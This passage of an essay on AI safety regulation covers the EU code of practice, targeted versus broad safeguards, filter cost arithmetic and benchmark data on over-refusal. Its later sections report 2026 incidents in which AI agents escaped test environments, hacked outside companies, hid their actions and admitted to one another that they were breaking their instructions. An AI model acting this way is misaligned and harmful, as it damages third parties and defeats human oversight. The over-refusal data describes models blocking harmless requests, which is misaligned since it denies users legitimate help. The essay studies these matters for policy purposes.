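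An appendix lists the required controls and the objective of each. For example, signatories must encrypt the weights to prevent unauthorised access, check the backgrounds of staff to keep out hostile insiders, and run models in isolated environments to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out. A signatory may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. The listed controls are close to baseline measures, since a company needs them whether its assessment is mainly about weapons or manipulation.

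The security a model needs still depends on its capabilities, and signatories can phase in the controls as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Treating security separately also follows from the Act, since Article 55 requires cybersecurity in addition to mitigating systemic risks.

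### The report to the AI Office

Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe the identified risks, the results of the signatory's analysis, and all the safety mitigations and their limitations. The signatory must also explain how the mitigations meet Measure 5.1. That measure doesn't refer to individual risks, so the explanation need not match each mitigation to a risk.

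In the report, the developer must also compare the model's risks when the mitigations are in place to those of the model at its full capabilities. Suppose the biological risk falls from "critical" to "moderate" with the filter, the trained refusals and the vetting in place. If the AI Office trusts the estimates, it would know that the combination works, but not whether the vetting contributed anything. It may find the answer in the "detailed justification" that Measure 7.2 requires for why the remaining risks are acceptable. A careful developer would explain there what it relies on each safeguard to do. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail.

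*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, finds that providers have considerable discretion in how they evaluate and report biological risks. Differences in method and format make their results hard to compare. Evaluations have also focused on ordinary public release and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. These programmes can change the risk because approved users may face fewer safeguards. The developer of the biology model would need a separate assessment for its vetted laboratories, and could infer little about that risk from its public filter.

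A risk that nobody listed can still enter the process later. Signatories must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and monitor their models after release. Serious incidents and near misses are grounds for updating the report, and signatories normally update it at least every six months for their most capable models. The new risk then goes through the same steps as the others, though by then it may already have caused harm.

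### How the text changed, and how people received it

Earlier drafts gave the link between risk tiers and mitigations more prominence. The first draft (November 2024) covered mitigation in Measure 12. The second (December 2024) had one measure on mapping risk tiers to mitigations (4.3) and another on state-of-the-art mitigation (11.2). In the final text, the mapping is one item in a list of what a safety framework must contain, and "state of the art" has become a general standard. Signatories recognise that they will often have to meet this standard for a measure to count as appropriate.

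The third draft of the code, published in March 2025, was close enough to companies' existing practices to allow a detailed comparison. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the draft's safety and security measures with the commitments and practices that leading companies had adopted voluntarily.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting published a statement with the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They describe difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", but do not explain the wording of individual measures. One constraint was probably Article 55, which doesn't require every measure to address a named risk. A code that explains how to comply with that article could hardly add such a requirement.

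According to the statement, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to address this and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. Requiring a separate analysis for each risk is reasonable for a handful of the largest developers, but it would be a heavy burden for a small company whose model is well behind the frontier.

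Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. By contrast, Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help with the tiers in particular, because two companies can both stay below their own limit for biological risk when one has set it much higher than the other.

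### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, and the Commission can impose fines. Civil society groups had urged the Commission to use these powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, wanted regulators to focus on the few developers of the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

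The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered training data and copyright, and the other covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Neither account suggests that the AI Office asked companies to match each safeguard to a risk.

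During the summer, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October.

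ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission put more questions to the two companies on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious problem for a process that relies on developers to find and describe their risks.

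A panel of independent scientists helped to write the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that the AI Office asked companies about every case in which a model breached containment, and about what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The last question most directly concerns the link between risks and measures, because a company has to say what it learned about the risk and what it did in response.

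It is unclear how far the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The code goes further, since signatories promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. But the code is a way of complying with the Act, so the Commission would probably struggle to fine a company for breaking that promise where the Act does not apply.

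Some clauses let a developer go ahead with a riskier model because a competitor has released an unsafe one, which weakens the link between a tier and the measures it should trigger. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

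By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Publicly, it said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Loss of control and cyberattacks are on the chapter's fixed list, so signatories already had to treat them as identified risks. A company could still have overlooked the scenario in which its own agents attack outsiders during a test, and chosen its safeguards without considering it. The Commission would then have to decide whether identifying the right risk is enough if the company chose its safeguards for the wrong scenario.

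## Why direct measures at identified risks?

Four arguments favour choosing safety measures in response to identified risks. They concern how measures prevent harm, how to spend a limited budget, how to test a measure and judge whether it is proportionate, and the drawbacks of broad restrictions. Some support narrower measures than others.

### A measure has to interrupt a path to harm

A safety measure works by interrupting a path to harm, so a developer that has described the path can check whether a proposed measure acts on any part of it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) recommends that the description include what malicious users can do. The developer can then also show whether a measure would make the harm less likely or less severe.

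In the biology example, the attacker may have more than one way to complete a step. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attackers who want the model's help, but half of those it stops get the same guidance from another model. The filter then prevents 45% of the attacks, although testing it alone would give a figure of 90%.

Naming a hazard is therefore not enough. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, criticises AI governance for starting with a model's capabilities and then working out how they might cause harm. It recommends starting with the harm and looking for everything that contributes to it. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The levees broke, and the rebuilding produced a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the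 deaths. Similarly, developers try to stop chatbots from producing forbidden content, yet some users have come to harm through long conversations, which erode the effect of safety training. A filter that checks each answer separately could miss this kind of harm.

The argument from causation is incomplete, however, because knowing the path to harm makes it easier to choose a measure that works, but a measure chosen without that knowledge may also work. For example, securing a model's weights stops thieves whatever they plan to do with them.

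### Money and attention are limited

Engineers who spend a month on one safeguard cannot spend that month on another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, uses this argument to defend safety frameworks that cover only a few extreme risks. Sorting risks by severity and scale lets companies allocate resources according to likelihood and impact. The forum adds that capability thresholds help companies avoid both "premature investment in safeguards" and delays in adopting them.

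A developer should spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm, which isn't always on the largest risk. Suppose the budget is €1 million. One risk has an expected cost of €100 million a year, but the best available measure would reduce it by only 1%, or €1 million. Another has an expected cost of €10 million a year, and a measure would halve it, saving €5 million, so the developer should spend the money on the smaller risk.

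Improbable risks can still justify heavy spending. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths extremely serious, although the expected number of deaths is only one. A one-in-a-billion chance would not justify a huge investment unless the harm was catastrophic. People also pay extra to avoid large losses. Most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average.

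These calculations need estimates, which are poor for advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the estimates are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from experts rather than historical data. If each estimate in the €1 million example could be wrong by a factor of ten, a fivefold difference would be too small to show which risk to work on.

Limited resources sometimes favour broad measures. If the same €1 million paid for monitoring that prevented €2 million of harm from each of four risks, the monitoring would prevent more harm than either targeted measure.

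### Testing a measure and judging whether it is proportionate

Testers cannot easily check a claim that a filter makes a model safer until the developer explains what the filter protects against. They need to know which requests to send and how many the filter may let through.

Proportionality also can't be judged without an aim. EU courts generally ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether a less restrictive one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for what it achieves. Refusing all biology questions might be excessive if a filter can catch nearly all the dangerous ones, but reasonable for a week if someone has just found a way around the filter.

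Even official versions of the precautionary principle start from an identified harm. Sunstein describes European Commission guidance, adopted in 2000, under which authorities must identify potentially harmful effects and evaluate the science, which may be inconclusive, before relying on the principle. Their measures should be consistent with earlier ones and take account of the costs and benefits of both acting and doing nothing. Sunstein also suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and even stronger evidence might justify controls.

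Some tests, such as trying to break into the system that holds a model's weights, don't need a named risk. But someone has to decide how strong the protection must be, and that depends on the risk. Legislators can avoid that decision by requiring the best available technology. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, points out that many US health, safety and environmental laws do this or require minimum safety equipment. An inspector can check whether a company complies with such a rule, but compliance doesn't show how much harm the equipment prevents.

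### Precautions can create new risks

Broad restrictions also have side effects. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, collected case studies in which American efforts to protect health and the environment created new risks. In a later article, Wiener compared these to the harm that doctors can cause by treating a patient. Tumney's review *Risk versus risk* lists the book's four kinds of trade-off: offset, substitution, transfer and transformation. They differ in whether the new harm is of the same kind as the original one and whether it affects the same people. If the developer of the biology model refused all biology questions to prevent an attack with a pathogen, the trade-offs could look like this:

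| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | *Offset:* doctors lose help in recognising a natural outbreak, which infects the same population | *Transfer:* the attackers use another model and attack another country |
| Different kind of harm | *Substitution:* people make more mistakes with their medicines | *Transformation:* farmers abroad lose advice about crop disease, and then their harvest |

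Sunstein turns this into an objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle, which call for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that such a principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Keeping a new medicine off the market protects patients from side effects, but some may die for lack of it. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal.

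The cost of regulation can also be a risk. In 2001 the US government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. It would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives or more than a hundred. According to one estimate, every $7.25 million of regulatory spending leads to one death, because it makes people poorer and poorer people are less healthy. At that rate the stricter limit would have caused about 28 deaths. Sunstein does not endorse the figure, and other researchers dispute the link between spending and deaths. But a strong precautionary principle treats even a speculative harm as sufficient grounds for action, so it would count against the arsenic limit as well as for it. According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, critics consider weak versions of the principle trivial and strong versions self-defeating.

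Sachs replies that strong precaution is mainly a rule about who has to prove what. If an activity poses a serious threat, regulation applies by default until whoever wants to carry it out shows that the risk is acceptable. US drug approval works this way, and regulators do approve drugs. The default can be a warning or a restriction on where the activity takes place, rather than a ban.

Sachs accepts that regulation has costs and that strong precaution should not apply to every risk. But legislators need not give a speculative side effect the same weight as a documented danger. In 2008 Congress banned several phthalates, chemicals that can disrupt sexual development, from children's toys, even though manufacturers might have replaced them with something worse.

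Requiring regulators to analyse every trade-off can also keep them from acting. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to find the least burdensome way to deal with a dangerous chemical, which meant comparing the costs and benefits of a range of alternatives. Sachs blames this requirement for severely weakening the agency's power to restrict chemicals already on the market. Congress removed the requirement in 2016.

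Other critics think the analysis of trade-offs is biased. Sachs cites Hansen and Tickner, who argue that many of the supposed trade-offs were hypothetical, never occurred or were dealt with by the regulation itself. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, object that analysts look for a regulation's harmful side effects and neglect beneficial ones. Measures to cut carbon dioxide, for example, also reduce other air pollution. Refusing all biology questions might likewise prevent some bad medical advice.

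Sunstein's objection works against a rule that forbids anything that might be dangerous, but it is much weaker against a temporary restriction that a developer can lift by producing evidence, such as delaying a release until test results are available.

Trade-offs are also a problem for narrow measures. Wiener warns that people tend to focus on one target risk at a time and overlook other risks their decision affects. In slides for the OECD, Wiener recommends looking for "risk-superior" policies, which reduce several risks together. Someone persuaded by *Risk vs. Risk* should therefore check every measure for side effects, and may prefer a broad one as a result.

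### How many harmless requests does a filter block?

A calculation shows how much the scope of a filter can matter. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 seek dangerous help with biology. A filter blocks 90% of the dangerous requests it checks and 1% of the harmless ones.

The developer could apply the filter to all requests, or only to the 50,000 a day (0.5%) that concern sensitive biology. But the system that picks these out will miss some dangerous ones, because people can disguise a request as fiction or split it into innocent-looking questions. Suppose it misses 20 of the 100 dangerous requests.

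| Requests per day | Filter on all traffic | Filter on sensitive biology |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | About 100,000 | About 500 |
| Dangerous requests stopped | 90 | 72 |
| Dangerous requests let through | 10 | 28 |

Compared with the wide filter, the narrow filter blocks about 99,500 fewer harmless requests but lets through 18 more dangerous ones. The wide filter therefore blocks about 5,500 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. The narrow filter also doesn't block dangerous requests on other subjects, such as malware, which a general filter for dangerous content might catch.

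If wrongly blocking a request costs its user €1 on average, the wide filter is worth using when each extra dangerous request it blocks would cause more than about €5,500 of expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of a €10 billion disaster is €10,000 of expected harm, so the developer should use the wide filter. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected harm is €1,000 and the narrow filter is better. Nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably enough to tell these cases apart.

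The example also assumes that the filter makes mistakes equally often on all subjects, which is unlikely. A filter for dangerous biology should rarely block a recipe or a business letter. If it blocked only 0.01% of harmless requests outside sensitive biology, the wide filter would wrongly block about 1,500 requests a day instead of 100,000. It would then block only about 55 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it caught. The case for a narrow filter therefore depends heavily on how often the filter wrongly blocks ordinary requests.

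### Over-refusal in current models

Over-refusal is a model's tendency to decline harmless requests. Researchers measure it with prompts that look dangerous but are not. XSTest (2023) has 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and similar but unsafe prompts for comparison. For OR-Bench (2024), researchers used language models to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded alarming. Its hard subset consists of prompts that several leading models refused at the time. FalseReject (2025) is another set designed to provoke mistaken refusals.

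In August 2026, Jordan (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten test sets, some harmless and some harmful. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it as one. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject |
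|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to show differences between these models, but the newer sets still cause many mistaken refusals. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, both small models from 2025, made the most. Researchers chose the prompts to provoke refusals, so these rates are poor estimates of refusals in everyday use and can't replace the 1% in the filter example.

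The scoring method also affects the results. Searching for stock refusal phrases is simple, but Jordan found that it would put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate across all the prompts at 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also uses a model as judge, but counts both direct and indirect refusals.

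The table leaves out requests that a company's separate classifier blocked, which makes a big difference for Opus 5. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model refused another 6.2%. The total of 23.6% is close to GPT-5 mini's rate. Almost three-quarters of these mistakes came from the classifier, the kind of measure that developers usually present as targeted.

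A model can refuse far fewer harmless requests than another model and still refuse nearly as many harmful ones, though the result varies by benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash refused less than half as many of the harmless prompts in FalseReject as GPT-5 mini did. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, it refused 94.9%, against 97.4% for GPT-5 mini. The gap was wider on HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, at 82.2% against 94.2%.

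*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compares 21 mostly older models that anyone can download and finds almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. A model therefore doesn't need to refuse many harmless prompts to be safe, and refusing many doesn't guarantee that it is.

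For any given filter, setting a higher bar for blocking lets more dangerous requests through. The comparison does not contradict this, because models also differ in how well their developers trained them to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer needs a better filter to block fewer harmless requests while also letting fewer dangerous ones through, which is why the EU code's recital (f) associates targeted methods with more technical effort.

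Over-refusal can also affect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The earlier Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

### Who chooses the risks?

Critics object that targeting suits developers because it lets them decide which risks count. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks most useful for risks that go beyond what existing tools make possible, could cause severe harm on a large scale, have a credible path to that harm, and could be sudden or irreversible. Its members' frameworks all cover at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The slow harm that some people suffer from long conversations with chatbots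 might not meet the forum's criteria. The forum notes that many developers have separate policies for other risks, but those policies may not include a commitment to stop a release.

Developers can also apply the criteria in their own interest. If a developer counts only the risk that its model adds to what is already available, every unsafe release by a competitor makes its own model look safer. The forum itself warns that this could gradually increase accepted risk, or "risk creep". Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk levels an important political question, which companies were answering themselves because regulators had not. The EU code has since specified four of the risks, but developers still set their own risk tiers.

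The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on research into other industries to explain why even sincere companies may choose badly. Companies lack independence and mainly represent economic interests, and their internal routines can filter out the risk information that regulators want. The essay recommends involving outside experts in decisions about where and how to reduce risk. Other scholars consider it unrealistic to take the task away from developers, who have far more expertise and money than governments.

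The objection is a good reason not to let developers draw up the list of risks alone, but a weaker reason to give up targeting, since legislators can name the risks instead. Developers would also have a lot of discretion over broad measures, because they would decide how strict to make them. Outsiders might find it even harder to hold developers to account under broad measures, because a developer that has named no risk has made no specific claim to disprove.

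Still, if a developer has to act only on the risks it has identified, it can save money by not looking very hard. Sachs would shift the burden of proof partly because a company that has to show its product is safe enough before selling it has a reason to investigate the dangers. But the regulator would still have to decide what the company must prove. A developer can present evidence about biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it can hardly show that its model is free of dangers that neither it nor the regulator has thought of.

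## Why take measures that do not depend on knowing the risk?

A developer can aim a measure only at a danger that somebody has noticed. Supporters of broad measures worry about unnoticed dangers, and they expect general-purpose models to have many.

### What a list of risks leaves out

Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Some of this is neglect, which a rule could correct. For instance, the EU code's precautionary recital has developers extrapolate from current trends, so they list some risks earlier.

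No rule could make a developer's list of risks complete, because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the software around it. For example, a customer might be able to give an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision) any combination of 20 tools. There would be 2²⁰ possible combinations, or just over a million, without counting the different tasks. Most are harmless and a developer can group similar ones, but it can't examine them all.

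In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define frontier AI partly as AI whose abilities and wide use may lead to major risks that are hard to anticipate fully. They add that risks also emerge from the way models, tools and organisations interact, so a tester who checks a model's answers one at a time could miss them.

People who want to do harm may respond to a safeguard by switching to a route it doesn't cover. Suppose 90 attackers use three routes to the same goal, with 30 on each. A developer has identified two of the routes and stops 90% of the attackers on both. That stops 54 of the 90 if those attackers then give up, but none if they all switch to the third route. Vetting users to turn away half the attackers, whatever they planned, would stop only 45, but those 45 would have no other way to use the model. The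 argument is weaker for accidents, because nobody is trying to get round the safeguards. AI agents are somewhere in between, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try to get round it.

Other harms build up slowly. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh give AI's effects on employment and education as examples, and recommend sustained monitoring and early adjustment. A risk scenario describes a chain of events, which suits a biological attack better than students learning slightly less each year. But a government can track exam results without deciding in advance which product might lower them.

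None of this proves that the missing risks are serious. A list could omit a thousand minor kinds of misuse and still include the three risks that account for nearly all the expected harm. The case for broad measures therefore depends on how much of the harm comes from unlisted risks, which is hard to infer from how many there are.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting particular dangers and preventing them. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. His example of anticipation is a ban on certain drugs, and his example of resilience is an innovative drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases (quoted by the blogger marhar, 2007).

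Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better, but accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, summarises the reasoning for resilience: if many or even most serious risks are surprises, it is more rational to get better at withstanding disasters. Wealth helps because a rich society can spend more on dealing with whatever goes wrong.

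This argument doesn't support every broad measure. A pause in AI development would guard against unlisted dangers, but Wildavsky considered avoiding change risky and argued that taking risks makes life safer. People who agree that many dangers are unforeseeable can therefore disagree about whether to slow AI development or prepare society for it.

Most governments do some of both. In natural disasters, for example, authorities have to decide how much to invest in defences and how to deal with the aftermath (Lodge, 2009). Lodge adds that managing risk includes understanding weaknesses in everyday practice as well as preventing direct threats.

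Some proposals for adapting society to AI apply the same idea. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, looks for measures that would help, or at least do little harm, under many views of the danger. One is to sequence the genetic material in wastewater regularly and flag anything that is growing exponentially. This would give early warning even of an entirely new virus. It would work whether an attacker had used the biology model, a competitor's model or no AI at all, and it would also detect a virus that had leaked from a laboratory.

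Todd also recommends protective equipment, air filtration and ultraviolet light to slow the spread of an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would infect 1.8 others, and each of these three measures cuts transmission by a fifth. One measure reduces the figure to 1.44, two reduce it to 1.15, and all three reduce it to 0.92, so the outbreak shrinks. No single measure would stop the outbreak, so a measure tested alone could look useless.

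These measures still respond to an identified risk, a pandemic, but they don't require knowing which virus will cause it or where it will come from. Measures therefore differ in how much they depend on knowing the risk.

Resilience also requires people to find out about mistakes. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

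Learning from mistakes does not help if the first one is fatal. Todd describes losing control of a sufficiently powerful AI as a mistake that humanity can make only once. Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm would presumably apply here. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release and keeping the option to shut a system down. These tests target particular dangers, but a working shutdown switch is useful whatever has gone wrong.

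### When does a broad measure prevent more harm?

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let *H* be the total expected harm from an AI model, and let *s* be the share of it that comes from identified risks. A targeted measure removes a fraction *a* of that share, so it prevents harm of *a* × *s* × *H*. A broad measure removes a fraction *b* of all the harm, so it prevents *b* × *H*. If both cost the same, the broad measure prevents more harm when:

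*b* > *a* × *s*

If the targeted measure removes 80% of the harm from identified risks (*a* = 0.8) and those risks account for half of all harm (*s* = 0.5), the broad measure must remove more than 40% of all harm to do better. Few broad measures short of a ban are likely to remove that much.

But 80% is a lot to expect from one targeted measure. Suppose a developer has identified ten equally serious risks, and a filter removes 80% of the harm from one of them. The filter removes only 8% of the harm from all identified risks, so *a* is 0.08. The table shows how much of the total harm a broad measure at the same price would have to remove.

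| Share of harm from identified risks (*s*) | If *a* = 0.8 | If *a* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 1.6% |

A broad measure compares much better with a single filter than with a full set of safeguards, although the full set would normally cost more than the filter.

The better choice can also change as a developer works through its list. In the first example, where *a* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5, the targeted measure removes 40% of all harm, so it is a better first choice than a broad measure that removes 30%. It leaves 60% of the original harm, with 10 percentage points from identified risks and 50 from the rest. A second targeted measure that was just as effective would remove 8 of those points. The broad measure would remove 18, assuming that it works equally well on whatever harm is left, so it is the better second choice.

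#### Why nobody can observe *s*

To calculate *s*, a developer would have to know how much harm to expect from risks it hasn't identified. Past incidents give some indication, because investigators can check how many came from risks that had already been identified. But new models have new abilities, and one rare disaster could cause more harm than all previous incidents combined.

Another way to estimate how many risks have been missed is to have two teams list risks independently. Suppose each team finds 20 risks, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's risks. If its 20 risks are also half of all the risks there are, the total is 40. The two teams have found 30 between them, so about 10 are missing. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many faults their inspections missed.

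The method assumes that the teams don't share blind spots. If both teams have the same training, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate of missing risks will be too low. The method also counts risks without measuring how much harm they would cause, so it doesn't produce a value for *s*.

The value of *s* also depends on wording. A developer that replaces "theft of the weights by criminals" with "loss of control over the model" has identified a larger share of the possible harm, so *s* rises. But its lock on the weights now addresses a smaller share of the identified harm, so *a* falls. Vaguer wording can make the developer's list of risks look more complete, but the product *a* × *s* stays the same because the lock prevents as much harm as before.

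#### How lost benefits change the result

Broad restrictions often take more away from users than narrow ones do. Let *D* be the additional benefit that people lose under the broad measure, in the same units as *H*. The broad measure is then better overall only if:

*b* > *a* × *s* + *D*/*H*

Suppose the expected harm is €100 million and the broad measure costs users €20 million more in lost benefits. With *a* × *s* at 0.4, the broad measure must remove more than 60% of the harm instead of 40%. If the expected harm is €1 billion, the same loss raises the requirement only to 42%. Two people who agree about everything a restriction does can therefore disagree about whether to adopt it if one expects ten times as much harm as the other.

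*D* can also be negative. Todd points out that measures against engineered pandemics would also reduce ordinary respiratory infections. A broad measure with such side benefits can be the better choice even if it removes less AI-related harm than a targeted one does.

### Grouping risks by their structure

Google DeepMind took a middle position in its 2025 approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. By this it meant a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The company groups risks by features such as who, if anyone, intends the harm, so that similar measures can address a whole group. More familiar categories, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, group risks by subject.

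| Group | How the harm comes about | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intends it, against the developer's wishes | A hacker gets help with attacking infrastructure | Keep dangerous abilities away from such users |
| Misalignment | The model knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The model gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Train the model better, and limit the damage if training fails |
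| Mistakes | The model does not know that its actions will cause harm | An agent overloads a power line that needs maintenance | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one of them would not prevent it | Competing companies all cut back on safety testing | New norms and institutions |

The groups can overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, and DeepMind would then combine measures from both groups.

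Grouping is most useful for misalignment. DeepMind treats the model like an employee it can't trust, limiting its access, keeping logs and monitoring it for unusual behaviour. These precautions don't depend on the model's goals, so they still apply if it develops one that nobody predicted.

DeepMind's approach to misuse is closer to ordinary targeting. It describes plausible attacks, tests whether the model has the abilities they require, and introduces safeguards if it does. The tests could miss an attack that nobody has described. However, safeguards introduced for one attack, particularly security and vetting, may also stop others.

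DeepMind offers no common strategy for structural risks and leaves them out of its technical plan. It says that each risk often needs its own solution. Many of the slow harms to jobs and education are structural risks, so the approach does little about these harms, which are one of the main reasons for wanting broad measures.

DeepMind also assumes that AI abilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them. It thinks that without this assumption, some major problem would very likely go unforeseen. It leaves novel risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for future work.

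### Were the incidents of 2026 on anyone's list?

OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that they had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 agents took part, looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions.

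Developers' risk lists already covered the general risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, because the EU code requires signatories to include them. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities at the time, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The test, meant to measure one identified hazard, itself created a path to harm.

It is much less likely that anyone had written down the particular scenario, in which more than a thousand agents attack another company in search of answers to an assignment. The incident therefore suggests that *s* is high if investigators count general risks, but low if they count detailed scenarios. A handful of incidents can't show whether *s* is high or low, especially since the harm they caused was small compared with the disasters that worry developers most.

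The incidents at other companies were more ordinary. Anthropic discovered Claude's attacks on three organisations when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Mondaq attributes the models' internet access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests with it. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error gave the model internet access. A routine check that the test environments were cut off from the internet might have prevented these incidents, without anyone having to predict what the models would do.

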